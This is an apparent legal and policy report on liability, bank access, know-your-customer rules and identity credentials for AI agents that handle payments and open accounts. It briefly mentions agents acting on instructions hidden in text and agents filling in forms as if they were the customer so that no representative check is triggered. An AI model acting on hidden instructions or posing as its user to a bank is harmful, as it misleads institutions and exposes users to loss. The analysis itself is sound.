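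The final statute lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. A provider can therefore argue that Maria's instruction or a thief caused the wrong payment. It can also rely on its contract.

Defendants who are barred from arguing that the AI acted on its own can still argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted what it would do. This may bring back part of the banned defense, because the evidence for both arguments may be identical. A court could distinguish them by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and ignoring how unexpectedly the software caused it.

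AB 316 also applies to those who "used" the AI. If the mill sues the bakery in California over false statements by the bakery's AI agent, the bakery can't blame the agent's autonomy. The law keeps responsibility with people and companies but does not determine whether the user or the provider is liable.

### Europe's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, removes several of the obstacles that an American plaintiff would face. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An older AI agent could come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

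The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. Its recitals (explanatory notes) extend this to software that runs in the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, even if a warning lists every conceivable problem. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a $100 cap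 would not work.

The directive also eases the problem of proof. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question; or
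- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

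A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. It usually cannot argue that the defect arose later if its own update, or its failure to supply a safety update, caused the defect. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

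Maria would still recover nothing for a €4,000 payment to the wrong roofer. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property they use only for work and data they use even partly for work. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. If the AI agent wiped the family photographs from her laptop, she could claim the cost of restoring them. Even then, the bakery could not claim in its own right, because it is a company.

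In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims under national fault rules easier to prove, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year. National contract and negligence law therefore still governs the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause at a bank.

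### Should the user or the provider pay?

A rule that puts the loss on users encourages them to write clear instructions, set low limits and check their statements. Only the user knows, for example, which roofer she meant. But she can't retrain the model or strengthen its defences against hidden instructions, and she sees too few errors to know how risky the AI agent is.

Imagine a provider with a million users, of whom one in a thousand loses $4,000 each year, for a total of $4 million. A check on payees that costs $1 million a year and halves the losses would save $2 million, so it would be worth building. A provider that bears the losses will build it, and can charge each user $2 a year to cover the remaining losses and $1 for the check. If users bear the losses, the provider gains from the check only if customers notice that its product is safer and choose it for that reason. But a user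 who never bears the losses might give the agent access to her main account when a card with a $500 limit would do.

This favours putting most of the loss on the provider when the AI agent disobeys a clear instruction or acts on instructions in hidden text, and on the user when she gives a careless instruction or turns off a sensible limit. It would also lead to more disputes over which of these happened, and settling them could cost more than many of the payments are worth. Charging the user a fixed amount, like the $50 that cardholders can owe after a theft, would be cruder but cheaper to apply.

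Insurance could make either rule easier to bear, though insurers are becoming cautious. This year the industry body ISO introduced an exclusion for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026). One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). According to LaPorte's opinion piece *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies.

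These exclusions matter less for a wrong payment than they may seem to, because general liability policies seldom covered purely financial loss anyway. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover liability for software failures, which is more useful to a provider than to a bakery. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses that deploy AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that it covers situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies. A liability policy generally pays what a business owes to others, so the bakery would need different cover for money it loses when its own AI agent misdirects a payment.

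Neither rule helps much if the liable party can't pay. A company with $50,000 in assets has little financial reason to prevent a $5 million loss, because it can lose only what it has. It may also be impossible to find anyone to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position.

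The revised European directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, to pay victims of defective products when the liable company is insolvent. Legislatures could also require operators of AI agents to carry insurance, as they do for drivers. This would be hard to enforce while agents can use their customers' logins, because a bank that cannot tell an agent from its user cannot check whether the operator is insured.

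## May an institution turn away an AI agent that its customer has authorised?

In the United States, a private institution may usually turn away an AI agent that its customer has authorised. Agency law lets customers appoint someone to act for them, but it does not oblige anyone else to deal with that person, so the institution can insist on dealing with the customer directly. A bank can also set conditions on who uses its website, and customers accept those conditions when they sign up for online banking.

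State legislatures have limited this freedom where the customer appoints a person. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have enacted, a bank needs a good reason to reject a notarised power of attorney, the document by which a customer appoints an agent. If it has none, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the customer's legal costs. The Act does not cover AI agents, because it requires the agent to be a person. The customer could in theory appoint the AI agent's provider instead, but the bank would only have to recognise the provider's authority and could still refuse to let its software log in.

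### The restrictions of October 2026

JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab said within one week in October 2026 that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, a month earlier, and Schwab was blocking it dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised connectors read balances. Albu describes the three banks' positions in more detail.

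| Bank | What it blocks | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside AI agents in client accounts, until its own protective tools are ready | "Rogue agents" that could number in the thousands |
| Citi | Logins and transactions by outside AI agents | Protecting customers' accounts and information |
| Bank of America | AI agents' access to consumer deposits, until it has protocols on who is liable | A human should approve money leaving an account, and customers must be able to trace money that an agent has moved |

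The security reason is serious because banks have trouble telling a customer's AI agent from an intruder when both use her login. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some of the agents banks detected attempted transactions. The liability reason is harder to assess because several banks rewrote their terms in November to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. If courts enforce those terms, the banks risk much less by letting agents in. But the terms probably can't override federal limits on how much a consumer can lose to a thief, so banks still have a reason to keep out software that might leak a customer's password.

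Bank of America could get the human approval it wants without banning AI agents. The agent could prepare a payment, and Maria could approve it in the bank's own app. PYMNTS's research arm found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, so many might accept this. Approving each payment would be tedious for someone with forty small invoices a month, though.

### Security or cheap deposits?

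Banks also have a financial reason to keep AI agents out. Suppose Maria leaves $20,000 in a personal checking account that pays 0.1%, the national average, so she earns $20 a year. At 4% she would earn $800, but she has never got round to moving the money. An AI agent could move it for her every month, leaving just enough for her bills.

Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. If the three banks had to pay 3% on those deposits, the annual bill would be $47 billion, or nearly half of what they earn together. Because banks fund their lending with cheap deposits, the economist thought the effects might spread through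 the financial system if many households used AI assistants this way.

The $47 billion is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since it assumes that every dollar starts to earn 3%. Customers need some of the money for next week's bills, and some of it belongs to businesses that already manage their cash closely. Apollo also sells investments that compete with bank deposits. But even a quarter of the estimate would be nearly $12 billion a year, which is enough to influence a bank's policy.

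Some direct evidence suggests that the banks are thinking about deposits. American lenders have told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle money into higher-yielding products. JPMorgan is building its own service for sweeping up idle cash, Smart Cash, while it keeps outside agents away from the same money. But the security problems would exist even if every checking account paid 4% interest, and Wells Fargo, which has as much reason as its rivals to worry about deposits, was not among the banks that announced restrictions that week.

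The security reasons seem strong enough to justify a pause while banks build better checks, but they would be less convincing as grounds for a permanent ban on all transfers. Sending $5,000 to a new payee is risky for Maria but makes little difference to a bank's overall funding. Moving the same sum every month to her own savings account elsewhere is fairly safe for her but expensive for the bank if millions of customers do it. If banks eventually let AI agents make the first kind of transfer but not the second, it will look much more likely that they are protecting their deposits. Requiring human approval would tell us less about their motives, because it both reduces fraud and slows the movement of deposits.

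A bank's motive may not matter much in law, because American antitrust law generally lets a company acting alone refuse to deal with a competitor. The law forbids banks from agreeing to shut competitors out, but similar announcements in the same week do not prove an agreement, especially when all the banks faced the same new product.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Blocking an AI agent is legally distinct from suing the company behind it. The leading case on such suits is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), in which Judge Milan Smith sets out the facts for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

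Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and repeated this afterwards. It wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website what software is visiting, which would have allowed Amazon to block it. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

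Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and had obtained information. It also had to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and it counted the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet as part of those losses.

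On March 9, 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer's permission is not enough once the website has refused access. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. She ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

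On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the hacking statute. The judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser communicates with Amazon and Perplexity's servers communicate only with the user's computer. In their view, the user gained access, with the Assistant as a tool. They did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal.

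Smith notes that the court in *Power Ventures* assumed access without discussing it. He adds that the hacking statute is mainly a criminal law, so courts must read any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If Amazon were right, ordinary shoppers might face prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon's evidence of harm was also thin. For example, it argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it.

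*Power Ventures* therefore still stands, and a provider whose own servers log in to a bank with a customer's password could lose where Perplexity won, because its computers would contact the bank's directly. Even for software on the user's machine, the court left open whether a provider might control it so closely that the provider itself gains access. Of two AI agents that do the same job for the same customer, one could be lawful and the other unlawful because of where the software runs. This is an odd way to decide how much a customer's permission counts, but it follows from a statute that Congress wrote to stop computer break-ins.

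Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10, as MediaPost reported, and the case returned to the trial court with no injunction in force.

Amazon then turned to contract law. The August opinion had noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, with a popup telling shoppers that "[c]ontinued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation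 could matter if it concerns how the Assistant works, because the ruling depended on which computers communicate with Amazon's.

Amazon's complaints about Muse resemble the banks' complaints about AI agents. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says users' details go into secure storage, where the agent can use a password without seeing it. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is more a commercial worry than a security one. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin reports that Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

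Terms of service are easier to enforce against customers than against an AI agent's provider, because the customers agreed to them. Amazon or a bank can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. To win damages from the provider, the institution would have to show that the provider had also accepted the terms, or had wrongfully led customers to break them. The Ninth Circuit left the second claim open when it said that it was not ruling on tort. An institution that can recognise the software and block it needs neither claim, since a ruling that an AI agent's visit isn't hacking does not oblige the website to serve the agent.

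### Section 1033 and the right to data

Federal law gives bank customers a right that could limit such blocking, but it covers only information. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires banks and other financial companies to give a consumer, on request, the information they hold about her account, including its transactions, costs and charges. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Maria can use this right for her personal account, but the bakery cannot use it because it is a company.

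Banks and financial technology companies disagree about who counts as a consumer's representative. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that let consumers send their data to any company they had authorised, provided the company told them what it would collect, took only what it reasonably needed for the service they had asked for, and renewed their permission every year. The banks could not charge for the data. A Kentucky bank and two banking groups sued, arguing that "representative" should be read alongside "agent" and "trustee", and so covers only those who, like agents and trustees, owe the consumer duties such as loyalty. On that reading, an app would need more than the consumer's permission to have a right to the data.

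An AI agent itself is unlikely to count as a representative, since American law treats software as an instrument, but its provider could qualify under the 2024 rule by following the procedures. If the banks are right, the provider would have to accept duties to Maria that most providers now avoid. If the agent is a program on Maria's own laptop, however, she could say that she is requesting the data herself and needs no representative.

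In 2025 the CFPB stopped defending its 2024 rule and told the court that the rule was unlawful. It then decided to rewrite the rule, and in August it asked the public who should count as a representative and whether banks should be able to charge for access. In October the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finishes the rewrite. The statute remains in force, but consumers can't count on the rule in the meantime. Section 1033 makes the right "[s]ubject to rules prescribed by the Bureau", so it is uncertain how much Maria could demand under the statute alone. For now, read-only access depends heavily on contracts. In 2025, for example, JPMorgan reached agreements under which data companies pay for access to its customers' information.

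Even if the 2024 rule were fully enforced, it would not let Maria's AI agent pay the mill. Section 1033 requires a bank to hand over information, not to carry out instructions. The data covered by the rule does include the account details needed to start a transfer. A payment company could use them to request money through the ordinary bank transfer network, much as a gym collects its monthly fee. But that company would need its own access to the network and Maria's authorisation, and the bank would not have to accept orders from her AI agent through its app or website. The rule also let banks refuse access on reasonable security grounds.

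### Licensed access in Europe and Britain

Under PSD2, the EU's payments directive, customers have a right that Americans lack: if their account is accessible online, they may use a licensed third party to start payments from it. The third party doesn't need a contract with the bank, and the bank must treat these payments like those the customer orders directly unless it has objective reasons not to. The bank can refuse access only for justified and documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

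In return, regulators supervise the third party. A company that starts payments needs at least €50,000 in capital and either insurance or a comparable guarantee. It must identify itself to the bank each time, may never hold the customer's money, and may not change the amount or the payee. A bank that has refunded an unauthorised payment can recover the money from the third party if that company was responsible. These rules settle part of the question that Bank of America is still working on, but they do not cover an AI agent that proposes the wrong roofer to a customer who then approves the payment.

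The licence goes to a company, so an AI provider would have to obtain one or work through a firm that has one. A European bank can still refuse an unlicensed provider that logs in as Maria. Maria will also usually have to approve each payment herself, although some small and repeated payments are exempt. For the forty small invoices, the AI agent would therefore often have to wait for her to give approval on her phone. European customers can have a right to use third parties while still giving the human approval that Bank of America wants.

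Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU and has gone further. In 2017 its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build standard interfaces for licensed third parties. It later made them let customers approve a third party once, with limits per payment and per month, after which the third party can move money within those limits without asking again. The banks had to offer this free for transfers between a customer's own accounts, including moving idle cash into savings. American banks have warned their regulators about these same transfers.

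## Can an AI agent open an account under know-your-customer rules?

An AI agent cannot open a bank account for itself, but in the United States it can do most of the work of opening one for somebody else. A bank that allows this must still follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require financial institutions to identify their customers and verify who they are. The US rules mainly concern the person who will own the account, and banks have little obligation to identify the person or software that filled in the application.

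The main American rule requires every bank to have a written Customer Identification Program, with procedures for collecting information about new customers, verifying their identity and keeping records. The rule implements section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 to fight money laundering and terrorist financing.

### Who counts as the customer

FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* defines the customer as "a person that opens a new account". According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a "person" can be an individual, a corporation, a partnership, a trust or various other organisations, along with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An AI agent is none of these under current law, though the last category would include software if the law ever made it a legal person.

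Under the rule, when an individual opens an account for a civic club that is not a legal person, the individual is the customer, not the club. If Maria tried to open an account for her AI agent, the bank would probably have to treat her as the customer too.

Someone who already has an account at the bank is not a "customer" under the rule, as long as the bank reasonably believes that it knows who she is. If Maria's AI agent is already logged in to her current account and opens a savings account at the same bank, the bank does not have to identify her again, so only her login connects her to the application. The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003) explains that regulators added this exception because banks had complained that repeated checks would be burdensome and upset existing customers.

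### Four facts and a reasonable belief

Now suppose Maria wants a personal savings account at a bank that has never heard of her. Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the bank must obtain four things before it opens the account:

- her name;
- her date of birth;
- a residential or business street address; and
- an identification number, which for an American is a taxpayer number such as a Social Security number.

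Maria's AI agent can enter all four facts in a few seconds. The bank has to obtain them "from the customer", but regulators don't always require customers to supply their own details. The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued with the banking regulators, lets one holder of a joint account supply the details of the others. A strict reader might still object that software is not the customer, but if Maria's husband can supply her details for a joint account, it is hard to see why her software can't.

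The bank must then verify enough of her details to form a reasonable belief that it knows who she is. It can rely on documents, typically an unexpired government identity card or passport with a photograph. It can also use other methods, such as contacting her, comparing her details with a credit agency's records, or checking references with another bank. Its procedures for these other methods must cover customers who never appear in person.

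Most of this establishes that Maria exists and that the details are hers, but not that she supplied them herself. An AI agent with a photo of her passport can upload it, and her details will match the credit agency's records whoever typed them. The bank is more likely to discover the agent if it contacts her, unless it does so by email and the agent also answers her email. Many banks also ask for a live selfie, which is harder for an agent to provide, but the rule does not require one.

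The bank can also open the account first and verify the customer's identity later, "within a reasonable time". Its procedures must set out what the customer may do with the account in the meantime, when the bank should close it, and when to report suspicious activity to the government. A cautious bank might accept deposits but block withdrawals until it has verified the customer. A less cautious bank could let an AI agent move money before anyone has looked at the passport.

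The bank must keep Maria's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its records of how it verified those details for five years after making the records. The rules do not require the bank to record who submitted the application or whether software did. An investigator would have to rely on whatever technical logs the bank had kept.

### Why the person at the keyboard was left out

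In 2002, the regulators proposed to count every signatory on an account as a customer, which would have required banks to verify anyone with power to sign for it. According to the Treasury Department, the regulators received about 500 comments on the proposed rules, and most of those on the definition of a customer strongly objected to including signatories. A company might have many signatories, who changed over time and were often employees. They were rarely present when the company opened the account, and federal law generally did not let a bank pull the credit report of someone who was merely authorised to use another person's account.

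Credit card banks added that a person can use somebody else's card by telephone or over the internet without being a signatory, so checking signatories would not show the bank who was using the account. Such a check would also not reveal an AI agent using a password that the customer had given it.

The regulators conceded, reasoning that banks should spend their limited resources on riskier customers. Under the final rule, a bank must seek information about the individuals who control an account, including signatories, only if it can't verify a company or other organisation by the usual methods. This was reasonable for employees with chequebooks, but it means a bank can now comply with the rule without knowing that its customer uses an AI agent.

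The rule treats human representatives in much the same way. If Maria gives her brother a power of attorney and he opens an account in her name, FinCEN and the other regulators regard him as "merely an agent", so Maria is the customer and the rule does not require the bank to verify her brother's identity. Banks may check it anyway, since forging a power of attorney is an obvious way to steal.

If Maria uses a power of attorney to open an account for her father, who has severe dementia, she is the customer the bank must verify, because he lacks legal capacity. An AI agent could not take her place, because a power of attorney has to name a person. It could still fill in the form with Maria's details.

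### The bakery and its owners

If the savings belong to the bakery, the company is the customer. The bank collects the company's name, its taxpayer number and the address of its place of business. It can verify the company's identity using certified articles of incorporation or a government-issued business licence. These checks do not prevent a bank from opening the account in Maria's own name by mistake. If that happens, Maria is the customer under the rule, and the bank has identified her correctly.

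Since May 2018, banks have also had to identify the beneficial owners of most companies, meaning the human beings who own or control them. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires the bank to identify each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Maria meets both criteria, so the bank needs only her details. If five friends each owned 20% of the bakery, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the bank would have to identify only whoever ran it.

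When a company opens an account, the "individual opening the account" must certify, to the best of that individual's knowledge, that the information about the company's owners is accurate. FinCEN's *Certification Regarding Beneficial Owners of Legal Entity Customers* is a standard form for this purpose. An AI agent can prepare the form but can't certify it, because the rules assume that this individual is a human being.

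The agent might tick the box without asking Maria. The bank may rely on the company's information unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it, so it could comply with the rule even if no person had read the certificate. This does little harm if the information is correct. But if the agent guessed wrong about who owns a more complicated company, nobody would have knowingly lied, so it could be difficult to hold anyone responsible for the false statement.

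The second test also creates a problem for Shawn Bayern's idea of a company that has no members and is controlled by software. Such a company is a legal person, so it could be a bank's customer, and the rule allows for companies with no 25% owner. But the bank must always identify one individual who runs an ordinary company, and a program is not an individual. To open an account, the company would have to name a human manager who doesn't actually run it. People already do this to hide a company's real owners, and a bank might not notice.

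Banks now have to obtain a human certificate less often. Under the 2016 rule, they had to identify a company's owners each time the company opened an account. In February 2026, FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* limited this to when the company opens its first account with the bank, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on what it was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for a check. In the last case, the bank can reuse the old information if the customer confirms, even orally, that it is still correct.

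Banks had long argued that the repeated checks were expensive and gave them no new information. WilmerHale, a law firm, agrees in its client note *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) that the checks had little value. That seems right for a company whose owner opens three accounts in a week. For AI agents, however, the change removes a point at which a human had to vouch for something. If the bakery already banks with Citi and its AI agent opens a second account there, federal rules may now require neither a new identity check nor a new certificate, and Citi's own ban on outside AI agents would then be a bigger obstacle than the law.

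On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed three changes, none of which concerns software. The first would write the February change into the rule permanently. The second would confirm that banks may ask about beneficial owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it. The third would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number. WilmerHale notes that the last two are politically controversial. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

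The proposal leaves the Customer Identification Program rule unchanged, but regulators may still strengthen it. The White House's May 2026 executive order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, gave the Treasury and financial regulators 180 days to consider doing so, with particular attention to identity cards issued by foreign consulates. The government has eliminated most requirements for American companies to report their owners to it directly, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. Opening a first bank account may therefore be one of the few times many small companies have to name their owners.

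### Persons "purporting to act"

The international standard is stricter about representatives than American law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, issues recommendations against money laundering that most countries have agreed to follow, but these bind banks only once a country has put them into its own law. Under a note to Recommendation 10, which covers customer checks, banks should verify both the identity and the authority of "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer". CFATF, the task force's Caribbean counterpart, reproduces the text in *Recommendation 10*.

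Under this standard, Maria's brother could open the account only after the bank had checked his identity and his power of attorney as well as her passport. New Zealand applies the idea broadly. In a factsheet reproduced on regalert.today, its central bank treats people as acting for a customer when they operate or transact on someone else's account. It lists signatories, second cardholders and holders of a power of attorney.

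Whether the duty covers an AI agent depends on the words "person" and "purporting". Software isn't a person, so a bank could conclude that there is no representative to check. This gap matters less if the agent is only Maria's tool, because the bank has already verified her, and it isn't expected to verify her web browser either. The gap is more serious when the agent decides things she would want to decide herself, such as which account to open or how much to deposit. A bank checks a representative's authority to find out whether the customer really wanted what the representative is asking for, and that is just as uncertain when software makes the request.

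The provider, however, is a person. If it applies to the bank openly on Maria's behalf, it fits the wording of Recommendation 10 quite well, and the bank should identify the provider and check that Maria authorised it. But if the agent fills in the form as though it were Maria, it is purporting to be her, so nobody is purporting to act for her and the bank has no reason to look for a representative.

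The table shows whom the bank would have to check when a new customer opens a personal account. The FATF's text does not mention software, so the last column gives the most natural reading of Recommendation 10.

| Who submits Maria's application | American rule | Recommendation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Her brother, with a power of attorney | Maria | Maria, her brother and his authority |
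| An AI agent that fills in the form as if it were Maria | Maria | Maria |
| A provider that says it is applying for her | Maria | Maria, the provider and its authority |

The last two rows show an incentive for providers to hide their role. A provider that discloses its role faces an extra check, which may delay the application or lead the bank to reject it, while a provider whose software poses as the customer avoids the check. Banks could reduce the burden on honest providers by verifying each one once and relying on that result for later customers, although they would still need evidence that each customer had given permission.

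The European Union already requires banks to check anyone who claims to act for a customer, through national laws that carry out its directives. From July 10, 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will impose this duty directly in every member state. Under Article 22, the information a bank must collect about the person acting includes full name, date and place of birth, and nationality for a human being, and registered name and address for an organisation. An AI agent has no place of birth or registered office, so it fits neither category. A European bank that knows an AI agent is involved will have to decide whether the agent's provider is acting for the customer or the customer is acting alone.

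The regulation's detailed standards are unfinished. In February 2026, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published a draft for consultation. One of its articles, *Identification and verification of the person purporting to act* (2026), covers the additional information that banks would have to obtain about such a person. The draft will not bind anyone until the European Commission adopts it, and the wording may change before then. Adding a sentence on software to that article would be a simple way to close the gap.

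Britain has a similar duty to the EU's. Singapore's central bank words its version more narrowly, referring to natural persons whom a customer appoints, so it is harder to apply to an AI agent or its provider. If Maria banked in Singapore and her AI agent applied for the bakery's account, the bank would have to identify her as the natural person acting for the company.

### Digital driving licences

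A passport photo is easy for an AI agent to copy and reuse. A digital credential can be harder to misuse, and American regulators have now confirmed that banks may accept one. FinCEN (2026) and four other agencies issued answers to frequently asked questions on September 8, including a definition of a "verifiable digital credential". It is a set of data about an individual that:

- carries the digital signature of the organisation that issued it;
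- is cryptographically bound to a device, such as a phone; and
- needs an "activation factor" to unlock it, either something the user knows, such as a PIN, or a physical attribute, such as a fingerprint.

A mobile driving licence from an American state meets this definition. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, a bank may treat an unexpired one as government identification if it shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank also needs the technology to read it and must consider any signs of fraud. Banks may refuse such credentials. They may also accept credentials from private companies, but must make sure the company authenticates people as thoroughly as the bank would.

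The agencies stress that the answers do not change the law or create new expectations for banks. The answers also do not cover software that presents a credential for its user, so banks have to work out the consequences from the definition.

Suppose Maria's AI agent reaches the page where the bank asks for identification, and she has a mobile driving licence on her phone. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, it can't present the licence without her phone. If the phone unlocks the licence with her fingerprint, she has to touch it, so she at least knows that her identification is being requested. This is better evidence of her involvement than an uploaded passport photo. But the definition also accepts a PIN. If Maria has given her agent the PIN and control of her phone, it may be able to present the licence while she sleeps, and the bank could receive the same signed data either way.

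Even a fingerprint shows only that Maria unlocked her licence, not that she read the application or agreed to a savings account with a $25 monthly fee. The answers on mobile driving licences concern human customers, so the bakery's bank would still need the company's own papers. If a bank also accepts passport photos, an agent that can't present the licence can submit a photo instead.

### Stablecoins

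AI agents can also hold money outside banks in the form of stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. Anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend the coins, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can.

Under current American rules, stablecoin issuers count as money transmitters. They must verify identities for some activity, including certain transfers above $3,000, but don't need a full Customer Identification Program. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires them to have one. FinCEN and the four agencies that later joined the FAQs proposed the details on June 22, 2026, in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). The comment period closed on August 21. The proposal isn't binding until the agencies adopt a final version, but the Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

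The Act requires an issuer to identify "account holders" with that issuer. If Maria opens an account with the issuer to buy $500 of coins, she is in much the same position as a bank customer, and her AI agent can't be the account holder. But if she buys the coins on an exchange and sends them to a key that her agent controls, the agent can pay the flour mill without anyone having opened an account with the issuer. The exchange probably identified Maria when she bought the coins, so an investigator might be able to trace the money back to her. That becomes harder once the coins have passed through several other keys, some of them controlled by other people's software.

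### "Know Your Agent"

Some companies that sell identity checks and payment services propose to close these gaps with "Know Your Agent" (KYA). Skyfire, Trulioo and Sumsub have all used the name for products or proposals. The details differ, but the usual plan is to verify the company or person behind an AI agent, record what the user has allowed it to do, and give it a credential that a bank or shop can check. The bank could then reject an agent that has no credential or a withdrawn one.

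No American rule on identifying bank customers requires "know your agent" (KYA) checks, although the name suggests a legal duty like the one to know your customer. Some vendors may advertise KYA as "compliance", but banks don't have to use it, even if they may find it useful. A bank can make KYA binding in a limited sense by writing it into its own procedures or its contracts with providers. Europe's licensing of payment companies is legally binding and achieves part of the same aim, but it doesn't certify the software.

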